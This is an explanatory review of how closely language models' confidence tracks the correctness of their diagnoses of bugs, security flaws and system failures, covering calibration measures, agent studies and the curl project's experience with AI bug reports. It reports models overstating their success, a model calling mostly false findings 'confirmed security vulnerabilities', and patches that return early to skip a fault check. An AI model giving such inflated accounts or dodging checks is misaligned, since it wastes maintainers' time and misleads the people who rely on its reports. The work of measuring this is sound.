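# How well language models' confidence matches the correctness of their diagnoses of bugs, data and methods

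## What a diagnosis is and how its confidence is scored

Programmers, system operators and data analysts routinely ask large language models why a program fails, what brought a service down, or whether a dataset supports a conclusion. The answer is a diagnosis, a claim about what is wrong and why. The model usually expresses some confidence in it, either as a number or through its tone. That confidence helps the recipient decide whether to act on the diagnosis, check it or ignore it, but only if it corresponds to correctness. This correspondence is called calibration, an idea that comes from weather forecasting. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example of a forecaster who is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain.

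A programmer has a test that passes on most runs and fails on a few, although nobody has changed the code. Developers call such a test flaky. The programmer pastes the test and the log of a failed run into a chat window, and the model replies, "The test fails because of a race condition in the cache. Take the lock before the read and the failures will stop." (A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.) The reply sounds certain, with no "probably" and no numerical estimate of its confidence.

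### Four claims in one reply

The reply contains four claims: something is wrong with the software (detection), the fault is in the cache (location), a race causes it (cause), and taking the lock will fix it (cure). Any of these can be true while the next is false. The failures may be real but come from the test's own setup code. The fault may be in the cache, but the cause may be an entry that expires too early. Or the cache may contain a race, but the proposed lock covers only one of the two places where it occurs.

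*AIOpsLab* (2025), a benchmark for agents that manage cloud services, has separate tasks for detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing failures. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark, which is now out of date and lists mostly agents of the GPT-4 generation, an agent named FLASH scores 100% on detection, 46% on localization, 36% on diagnosis and 55% on mitigation. It repaired failures more often than it explained them, but because the benchmark scores each task independently, we can't tell from these figures how often a correct explanation came before a successful repair.

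The same gaps appear in individual bugs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examines 24 bugs that the repair tool PatchAgent failed to patch in ten attempts each. For nine of them, the tool never reached the place the developers' patch changed. For another nine, the model started at the correct line but then moved on to edit something else. For the remaining six, it stayed on the correct line but produced patches that did not compile or did not stop the crash.

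A patch can also stop a crash without fixing the fault. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of operating system kernel crashes, describes patches that make a function return early, before it reaches the check that would report the fault. Anyone who judged the diagnosis by whether the crash stopped would mark it correct. In other runs, the agent's patch did resolve the original crash, but the program that reproduces it then hit a separate, older bug, so a good repair looked like a failed one.

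In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of four open-weight coding models into 76,537 single claims and used an automated checker to test each one against the source code and documentation. The checker rejected 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaves and 14.7% of claims about what a proposed mechanism would achieve. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to a program's settings for Redis, a data store, and reasoned that the program would call the method when it loaded its configuration. The method never ran, because the loader validates only the top-level sections. Even among runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one faulty claim, though often the agent later corrected it or the patch did not rely on it.

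A confidence figure means little unless it is clear which claim it refers to. Suppose a model reports that there is a problem, where it is, what caused it and how to fix it. In a hypothetical case, the probability is 0.95 that the problem exists, 0.80 that the location is right if the problem exists, 0.70 that the cause is right if the location is, and 0.80 that the fix works if everything else is right. Each claim is more likely than not given the ones before it, but the probability that the whole reply is correct is only 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.43.

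### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate token. For a reply of *n* tokens τ₁ to τₙ one can average these token probabilities or multiply them:

$$p_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(\tau_i)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{tot}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\tau_i)$$

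The product and the average of the token probabilities both measure how likely the model was to produce this text, not how likely the text is to be true. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the content. For example, 200 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.13. The average errs by being too high. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of line completions from models now several generations old, and completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

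A simpler way to measure confidence is to show the model its own answer and ask for the probability that it is correct. This is called stated confidence, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the number reflects evidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that models reuse a small set of values, most of them high.

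Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed combining these methods in 2022. The user asks the model to classify its own answer as true or false, then reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true", known as P(True). Some versions divide this by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so that probability assigned to variants of the two words doesn't lower the score. P(True) was a promising way to measure how well a model could judge its own knowledge in 2022, but in newer tests by Müller and colleagues, many models put it close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

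Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence without asking the model to assess itself. If the user asks the same question ten times and seven of the replies give a race condition as the cause, the confidence in that diagnosis is 0.7. Müller and colleagues compared this method with stated confidence, P(True) and a token-based score on long answers to science and arithmetic questions, as part of a benchmark of 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models. Only agreement was well calibrated. They point out that the method must fail when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets a confidence of 1.0. Someone also has to decide which replies mean the same thing, which is easy when the answer is a final number but hard when it is a paragraph about a cache.

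A model can give the same diagnosis repeatedly and still be wrong. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) had three models sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests at SAP by root cause, five times each. Every model gave the same category at least four times out of five on more than 88% of the reports. The models' majority label matched human labels much less well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated sampling measures confidence only if a model's answers can vary, and these had little room to do so because the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum.

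The remaining source, and the most common, is the unhedged sentence, such as "The test fails because of a race condition." It gives no probability, so the scorer has to assign one. The strict convention is to assign 100%, though a lenient scorer might assign 90%. If 35 out of 100 such sentences are true, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 65 percentage points on the strict reading and by 55 on the lenient one.

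### The measures

Number the diagnoses from 1 to *N*. Let *pᵢ* be the confidence in diagnosis *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if that diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated source of confidence satisfies

$$P(y=1\mid p)=p\quad\text{for every value of }p$$

Real data never fit this exactly, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the misfit. Sort the diagnoses into *K* groups of similar confidence. If group *k* has *nₖ* members, average confidence *cₖ* and a share *aₖ* of correct diagnoses, then

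$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k-c_k\rvert$$

ECE depends somewhat on where one draws the borders between groups. Overconfidence is a cruder measure, the average confidence minus the share correct when that difference is positive. Overconfidence on some diagnoses and underconfidence on others cancel out in this measure, but not in ECE if they fall into different groups. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses overconfidence alongside the other measures and reports, for instance, an average confidence of 73% for patches of which 35% were right.

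The Brier score drops the groups and takes the squared distance between confidence and outcome, case by case:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect. How good any other value is depends on the base rate *r*, here the share of diagnoses that are correct. Someone with no insight into individual cases, who knows only *r* and states it every time, scores *r*(1 − *r*). The skill score measures the improvement on that person:

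$$\text{Skill}=\frac{r(1-r)-\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative value is worse than that. Small positive values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the American site 538 reached about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

Discrimination, finally, is the ability to give correct diagnoses higher confidence than wrong ones. Its measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plainer meaning than its name. Draw one correct and one wrong diagnosis at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

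$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{correct}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{correct}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Only the order of the confidences enters into it. Halving every number leaves AUROC unchanged and may wreck, or rescue, the calibration.

### Three reviewers

In this invented example, a model has produced 100 diagnoses, of which 35 are correct, and three reviewers each assign a confidence to every diagnosis. Reviewer A always gives 80% and Reviewer B always gives 35%. Reviewer C gives 80% to 40 diagnoses, of which 30 are correct, and 10% to the other 60, of which 5 are correct.

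| Reviewer | ECE | Brier score | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 80% | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.89 | 0.5 |
| B: always 35% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: 80% or 10% | 0.03 | 0.122 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

All of A's diagnoses fall into one group, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.35, so its ECE is 0.45. The 35 correct ones each contribute 0.2² to the Brier score and the 65 wrong ones 0.8², for an average of 0.43. C has a group of 40 confident diagnoses and a group of 60 doubtful ones. The confident group is off by 0.05 (0.80 against 0.75) and the doubtful group by about 0.017 (0.10 against 0.083), which gives an ECE of 0.03 when weighted by group size. C's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 35 correct diagnoses with each of the 65 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The correct diagnosis has the higher confidence in 1,650 pairs (30 × 55), and the two are tied in 575. Ties count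 as half, so the AUROC is (1,650 + 287.5) / 2,275, or 0.85.

B has a perfect ECE, which is better than C's. But an engineer with time to follow up only 40 of the 100 diagnoses would find more correct ones using C's numbers. B gives every diagnosis the same confidence, so the engineer has to pick at random and can expect 14 correct ones. With C, the engineer can pick the 40 marked 80%, of which 30 are correct. The engineer can still learn from B's figure that about two thirds of the diagnoses will be wrong, but not which ones.

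The Brier score catches the difference because it contains both qualities. When all members of a group share the same confidence, it splits exactly:

$$\text{Brier}=r(1-r)+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-r)^2$$

The sum with *cₖ* is a penalty for miscalibration. The sum after the minus sign is a credit for forming groups whose accuracy differs from the average. A's penalty is 0.2025 and its credit is 0. Both are 0 for B. C's penalty is 0.001 and its credit is 0.107, which together bring 0.2275 down to 0.122.

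Recalibration can therefore fix only part of A's problem. It uses cases with known outcomes to map raw confidences to better ones, and it would turn A into B by lowering every 80 to 35. No mapping can turn A into C, because A's confidences don't distinguish one case from another. Müller and colleagues warn of the same problem in real models. When nearly all confidences cluster around a value close to the model's accuracy, ECE looks excellent, but the confidences don't help in deciding which answers to trust, so reports of a drop in ECE should also give the AUROC.

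### Why a diagnosis is harder to mark than a quiz answer

Every formula above assumes that *yᵢ* is known. A multiple-choice quiz comes with an answer key, but someone has to judge whether a diagnosis is correct, and the first difficulty is that a correct diagnosis can be worded in many ways. Older benchmarks for system failures compared an agent's answer with a fixed label, such as the name of the faulty service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 failures staged in live cloud systems, reports that agents often got no credit for correct diagnoses because the wording did not match. It replaces the label with a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers by comparing the diagnosis with a description of the true root cause. The questions cover whether the diagnosis names the component where the trouble began, whether it gets the details of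 the fault right, and whether it overstates or understates the damage. The pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis that misses one of these dimensions altogether fails.

The benchmark's regular judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Two other models in the same role agreed with the expert on 85 and 88. These are good rates for a grading scheme, but wrong labels distort calibration scores, so a measured gap of a few points between confidence and accuracy could come from the judge's errors. Müller and colleagues left open-ended answers out of their scoring because they could not have distinguished a model's miscalibration from noise in the grading.

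Several causes can also be true at once. One of the *SREGym* failures starts with a connection timeout of 50 milliseconds and 30 permitted retries, adds a load of 3,000 requests per second, and then briefly stresses the processors. All requests time out and retry together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the stress has passed. An engineer might reasonably blame the retry settings or the load. A diagnosis that names only the momentary stress is true but incomplete, and would lead to a poor repair. The Brier score counts each diagnosis as either correct (1) or incorrect (0), with no value in between for one that is partly right.

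The categories of flaky tests overlap. Berndt and colleagues had to add rules to their instructions, such as counting a memory fault as a concurrency fault if a race caused it, which raised the agreement between models and people from 0.50 to 0.63. They conclude that a flaky test may need several labels. Under their rules, concurrency accounts for 130 of the 559 reports, or 23%. The share is 39% for unit tests and 19% for tests of the whole running system. So a model that blamed concurrency for every flaky test at SAP, in the same unhedged tone as the opening example, would be right less than a quarter of the time.

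The base rate for the narrower claim of a race condition depends heavily on the definition. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) classifies 13 of 53 tests under concurrency, and only one of those as a "race condition". Another 18 come under "async wait", which includes tests that check a result before a background operation has finished. Many programmers would also call that a race. The claim is therefore true of one of the 53 tests under the narrowest definition and of up to 31 under the broadest.

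Running the project's tests is the usual way to check a fix, but tests can be incomplete, wrong or flaky, as Spiess and colleagues point out. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examines failed repairs of regression errors, which are faults that a later change introduces into working software. It attributes 44% of the failures to a wrong diagnosis and another 24% to weak tests that let wrong patches through. Wang and colleagues describe a run that was officially successful even though it left a required feature of a web browser switched off by default. The benchmark does not run the only test that would have caught this.

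Checking by hand is better but takes a lot of work. In Wang and colleagues' study, the automated checker rejected 8,540 of 76,537 claims. People reviewed 896 of the rejected claims and confirmed that 773 were errors. They did not search the accepted claims for missed errors because that would have taken too much effort, so the reported overall error rate of 9.6% is a lower bound.

Researchers who stage a failure know what they broke, but for real failures the answer treated as correct is usually what somebody wrote down. In the SAP reports, developers fill in the root cause when they file the report. The resolution comes later and is missing from 27% of the reports. Part of the correct answer is therefore a person's earlier diagnosis, and nobody recorded how confident that person was.

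## Confidence that a bug has been found and fixed

A model that repairs a bug also diagnoses it, because every patch rests on some belief about where the fault is and what causes it. Most measurements of confidence concern the patch, because a test suite can grade it automatically but a person has to read a diagnosis to grade it. Whether the patch works is only indirect evidence of whether the model identified the cause.

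Early results were poor. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and two other models of its time complete lines of Python, write short functions and repair one-line bugs. Confidence taken from token probabilities had an ECE between 0.09 and 0.73, depending on the task and the model. In the repair task, the researchers marked the faulty line, so the models did not have to find it. GPT-3.5 fixed 19% of the 120 bugs. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.60 and a skill score of −2.72, far worse than if it had stated 19% every time.

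Recalibration with known outcomes cut the average ECE across all tasks from 0.32 to 0.03, but for repair it left the skill score at or near zero. Recalibration shifts uninformative confidences to roughly the base rate, an effect Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse".

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested this in three much stronger models in February 2026. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects whose solutions touch an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, an agent (a model that works in steps, reading and editing files as it goes) wrote a patch. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the patch would succeed. It could read the code and its history but not run the tests.

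The second agent gave its estimate before, during and after the first agent's work. Before the work, it saw only the task and the repository. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once when asked for a verdict and once when asked to look for bugs first. A patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's tests.

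| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, asked for a verdict | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Patches that worked** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

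Only one estimate in the table is too low, Claude's 17% at the three-quarter mark. Estimates for individual patches also erred mostly on the high side. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches were below 0.3. A bias towards a model's own work can't be the main reason for the overestimates, since Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

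Discrimination was also poor, and seeing the finished patch did not seem to improve it. Before the work, when the agent had only read the task and looked around the repository, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. In the ordinary review of the finished patch, it was slightly lower, at 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51.

These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on only 22. The 95% interval for GPT is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models did worse with the patch, but this is weak evidence. If the patch made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all three would still do worse one time in eight, and the comparisons aren't independent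 because the models worked on the same tasks. The data therefore don't show that reviewing the finished patch gave an advantage. For GPT and Claude, they are also consistent with the reviewer doing no better than chance.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch may hurt an agent's judgement through anchoring. Without a patch, the agent has to consider what makes the task difficult. With one, it can simply judge whether the code looks reasonable, and code written by a language model nearly always does. In one task, the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the biggest risk, which was that nobody could know the exact name of the underlying Chromium setting without an outside reference. After the work, the reviewing agent estimated 82% because the logic seemed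 sound, but the patch failed. The tidy code was no evidence that its writer knew the setting's name, and it made that gap harder to notice.

### Doubt that carried no information

Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of the tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. The drops were not concentrated in the tasks that were going wrong, so an operator could not have used them to stop failing runs early. Average confidence on eventual successes and eventual failures differed by at most 0.05 throughout, and Claude's estimates dropped slightly more on the tasks that succeeded (by 0.46) than on those that failed (by 0.38). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints, although its drops in confidence had no significant relation to the outcome.

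Without recalibration, GPT and Claude had their lowest ECEs in the study as their estimates fell. Both reached 0.19, GPT at the three-quarter mark and Claude halfway through. The average estimates had fallen close to the success rate, but with AUROCs of 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude at those points, the individual estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Claude's average then rose from 17% to 61% once there was a finished patch to assess.

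In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different pattern on SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark. They let each model make up to 70 tool calls per task and asked after every call how likely it was to complete the task successfully. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident and more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved AUROC at first. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps AUROC was below its starting value. Of ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident, though most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing successes from failures as they worked.

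The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contradiction may have several causes. It seems likely to matter that Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second agent that was shown the first one's unfinished work. An agent shown an incomplete patch has an obvious reason to doubt it, whether or not the finished patch will work. In both studies, most models remained overconfident, and spending more time on a task did not reliably correct this.

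### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

With the adversarial prompt in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewing agent had to find and list problems such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a probability. This lowered the ECE of the review from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that received a probability of 0.7 or more fell from 72% to 45%. The number of steps the agent took rose from 12.7 to 23.4, and the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

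The adversarial prompt worked especially well on a patch for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The patch was meant to include a book's Project Runeberg identifier in search results. It added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields that the software fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw that this line matched the lines for other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The agent with the adversarial prompt traced the data further and found that the function `get_doc`, which builds the response, selects its own set of fields. That set didn't include the new identifier, so users would never receive it even if the search engine returned it. This agent gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

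The changed line was correct but the diagnosis behind it was wrong, so reading the line could not have exposed the fault. The diagnosis was that the identifier was missing because it had never been fetched, but a second piece of code further along would have dropped it anyway. The reviewer could see this only by opening a file the patch did not touch.

The prompt does not always have this effect. In another of their examples, a patch for a login service also failed, though the ordinary reviewer had given it 92% and the adversarial reviewer, which found only "minor concerns", had still given it 85%.

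Average calibration could also improve without a successful search for bugs. When only a quarter or a third of patches work, any instruction that lowers a model's confidence will improve its ECE, even if it lowers every estimate by the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by measuring the drop in confidence separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. A larger drop for the failed patches means that the prompt helped the model tell them apart from the working ones, while an equal drop means that it only lowered confidence overall.

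| | Drop on working patches | Drop on failed patches | *p*-value of the difference | AUROC, verdict → bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The adversarial prompt lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures. Recalibrating the ordinary verdicts with known outcomes gave a far better ECE, 0.01 against 0.30 with the adversarial prompt. The AUROC was 0.58, however, so most of that improvement must come from moving the numbers close to the base rate. Claude's confidence fell twice as much on failures as on successes, and Gemini's more than three times as much, which is what a real search for bugs should produce. But neither difference is significant. With the adversarial prompt, the interval for AUROC runs from 0.51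 to 0.76 for Claude and from 0.43 to 0.70 for Gemini. A larger sample could settle whether the prompt adds information for these two models.

The models also agreed with each other less when they looked for bugs. In the estimates before the work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, nearly always success, and were right in 13% of those cases. With the adversarial prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. A developer therefore learns very little when three models all confidently predict success.

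### Predicting success before writing any code

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench before attempting them. They compared these predictions with the benchmark's own scoring of each model's solutions. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models did not make better estimates in the Llama and GPT families, but in the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest.

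They then gave the estimates a price. A model received nine offers in a row, each a contract for one coding task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected profit is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

so a model should accept only when *p* is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and a perfect judge of its own ability would earn 50 cents per offer.

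After each contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and it could still see its earlier results. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at identifying which tasks it could do. No model lowered its average estimate of success to 50%, even when it could see that it had failed half the time.

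The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so those probabilities predict what a model will do. An overconfident agent will therefore start repairs that it should have passed to a person. In the longer SWE-bench tasks, models that reason at length before answering predicted their own success no better than models that don't.

### When the bug is a security hole

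Code can pass every ordinary test and still have a security hole. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 small Python programs for 100 tasks, each prone to a known type of vulnerability. They asked each model how likely each of its programs was to be secure. They counted a program as secure if it passed all its functional tests and none of the prepared attacks succeeded.

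Only about 14% of the programs from GPT-4o-mini were secure, compared with 17% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6% from Qwen3-Coder-Next. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) of the models' stated confidence were 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41, respectively. Qwen wrote the fewest secure programs and also had the largest share of confident failures. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) studies this combination.

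However, the models were told to assume that each program passed its functional tests, while the scoring counted every program that failed them as insecure. For GPT-4o-mini, 64% of the programs failed. A model could therefore judge a failing program's security correctly and still be scored as overconfident. When Siddiq and colleagues excluded the failing programs, GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and the other two models improved by similar proportions. So roughly a third of the measured error came from programs that failed their functional tests.

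The study also measures "false trust", the share of all programs that were insecure but to which the model gave a confidence of 0.8 or more. For GPT-4o-mini, it reports 33.9% in one place and 16.9% in another for the same tasks. The discussion section then presents the higher figure as the error rate among confident answers, which understates that rate. Only 14% of the programs were secure. Even if the model had given all the secure programs high confidence, 55% of its confident answers would have been wrong based on the lower figure and 71% based on the higher.

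Repairing real projects was harder still. In each of 125 tasks, the models received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and had to write a patch that would build, pass the project's tests and stop a working attack. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 16.4% of cases. It gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to nearly all of its failed patches, which made up 83.2% of all its patches. Many of the failed patches did not build, which a developer would notice at once. But among all the patches that did build, ECE was still about 0.5 for all three models.

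Siddiq and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence scores and sent the small programs that scored below 0.5 back to the model for repair. At most 2.4% were secure after repair. No model fixed any vulnerability that required replacing a dangerous function, such as one that can run hidden commands while loading a file. Typically the model left the dangerous call in place and added a superficial check around it. The ECE rose after the repair attempts for all three models, including from 0.22 to 0.74 for Qwen.

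### What tests leave undecided

All these studies rely on tests, and a patch can pass them for the wrong reasons, as the faulty claims that Wang and colleagues found in successful runs suggest. Correct code can also fail tests. Spiess and colleagues found that 6.9% of the lines GPT-3.5 completed exactly as the developer had written them still failed. The tests were flaky, and their results depended on things like network conditions and the order in which they ran.

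A correct repair can also fail a test because of a trivial detail. In one experiment, Siddiq and colleagues showed the models examples of vulnerable code next to secure versions. GPT-4o-mini then removed 61% of the vulnerabilities, but only 0.4% of its programs counted as both secure and working, mainly because of a missing line break. The test required a greeting followed by a new line, and the program printed only the greeting, so it scored zero even though the model had found and removed the vulnerability.

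The gap between confidence and correct diagnoses may therefore differ from the 38-point gap between confidence and passed tests. It could be larger, because some passing patches are based on a wrong explanation, or smaller, because some failing patches are based on a right one. To measure it, someone who knows the software has to read the explanations, as a program's maintainers do when someone reports a bug.

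### What confident bug reports cost the curl project

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions all over the world. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about the bug reports that language models produce. In *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, one of his weekly letters, he reported that the team had gone through 809 potential issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, which the team fixed. That was a useful harvest, but the team also had to examine nearly 700 entries that led to nothing.

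The tools had presented their findings as potential issues, whereas members of the public claimed to have found vulnerabilities, for which curl paid a bounty. By early 2026 many of these reports were what Stenberg called slop, text that people had generated with a model and submitted without checking. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven submissions once arrived within sixteen hours. None described a vulnerability, but some described genuine bugs, so the team could not simply discard them, and dealing with them "took a good while".

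Stenberg tried several remedies, as LWN reported from one of his talks. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project eventually closed the bounty.

In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had stopped being a problem since the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, in March. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Better models are one possible reason for the improvement, but the project also no longer paid a bounty, which removed the incentive to send in guesses. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models had become better calibrated.

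Most claims of a vulnerability were still wrong, though in a different way. In the week of *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, the team confirmed one of seven reports. The others tended to describe real bugs that no attacker could use, or unclear documentation. daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* puts the confirmed share at about 15% to 16%.

In May, someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In its report, the model described five of its own findings as "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The report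 also listed about twenty findings as ordinary bugs, and hardly any of those were false alarms. The findings with the most confident label were therefore the least reliable. However, five is a small sample, and a vulnerability is harder to identify correctly than a bug because an attacker must be able to exploit it.

A larger batch came in November 2026 from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg doubts that the company has said which model the service uses, but this is the most recent evidence here, and the models in the calibration studies above all date from February 2026 or earlier. The service sent an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five and found that 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and that three were not bugs at all. The suggested fix for the remaining one would have removed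 correct code and introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

| Reports to curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen hours in early 2026 | 7 | 0 | some |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 | not stated |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 were right that something was wrong with the code, but only five were right that it was a vulnerability. If each finding is treated as a claim made with full confidence, overconfidence was 9 percentage points on the first question and 89 points on the second. The reports made both claims in the same tone.

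Part of that gap comes from how the curl team judges the findings. The team had recently raised its requirements for even the lowest severity level, and Stenberg says the result should be read with this in mind. The line between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug is also not sharp. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, he described confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then withdrawing it as "just a bug".

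Checking these reports takes up the time of a small team. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each valid report, Stenberg has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and draft a public advisory. He wrote that this filled almost all his days and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. Better reports did not reduce the work, because they are long and detailed and take work to refute. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to the features and changes waiting for review.

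The curl maintainers can't routinely ignore reports, though. A later report described a flaw serious enough for them to schedule the next release a few weeks earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that this release would fix that flaw and 21 less serious ones. The serious flaw was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated as high severity.

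## Confidence about the root cause of a system failure

Root cause analysis is the search for the original fault behind a system failure. An online service usually consists of many programs that run on many machines and call one another over a network. Engineers diagnosing a failure in one have to work from the records it leaves behind while the service keeps changing, whereas the curl maintainers can settle a disputed report by reading code that doesn't change in the meantime.

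Symptoms often appear far from their cause. For instance, if a database server's disk fills up, the database slows down, a payment program stops waiting for it, and the shop's web page shows an error. The first alert is about the web page, three steps away from the disk. Engineers look for the cause using logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (regular measurements, such as memory use) and traces (the path of a single request from program to program).

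Records of system failures can have gaps, and faults can overlap. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested language models on root cause analysis. For one of their two datasets, they started with 16,205 faults that testers had deliberately caused in a small service called MicroSS. They kept 27% of these, discarding 3,683 that overlapped with the previous fault or followed it too closely and another 8,179 that fell into periods with more than half an hour of missing data.

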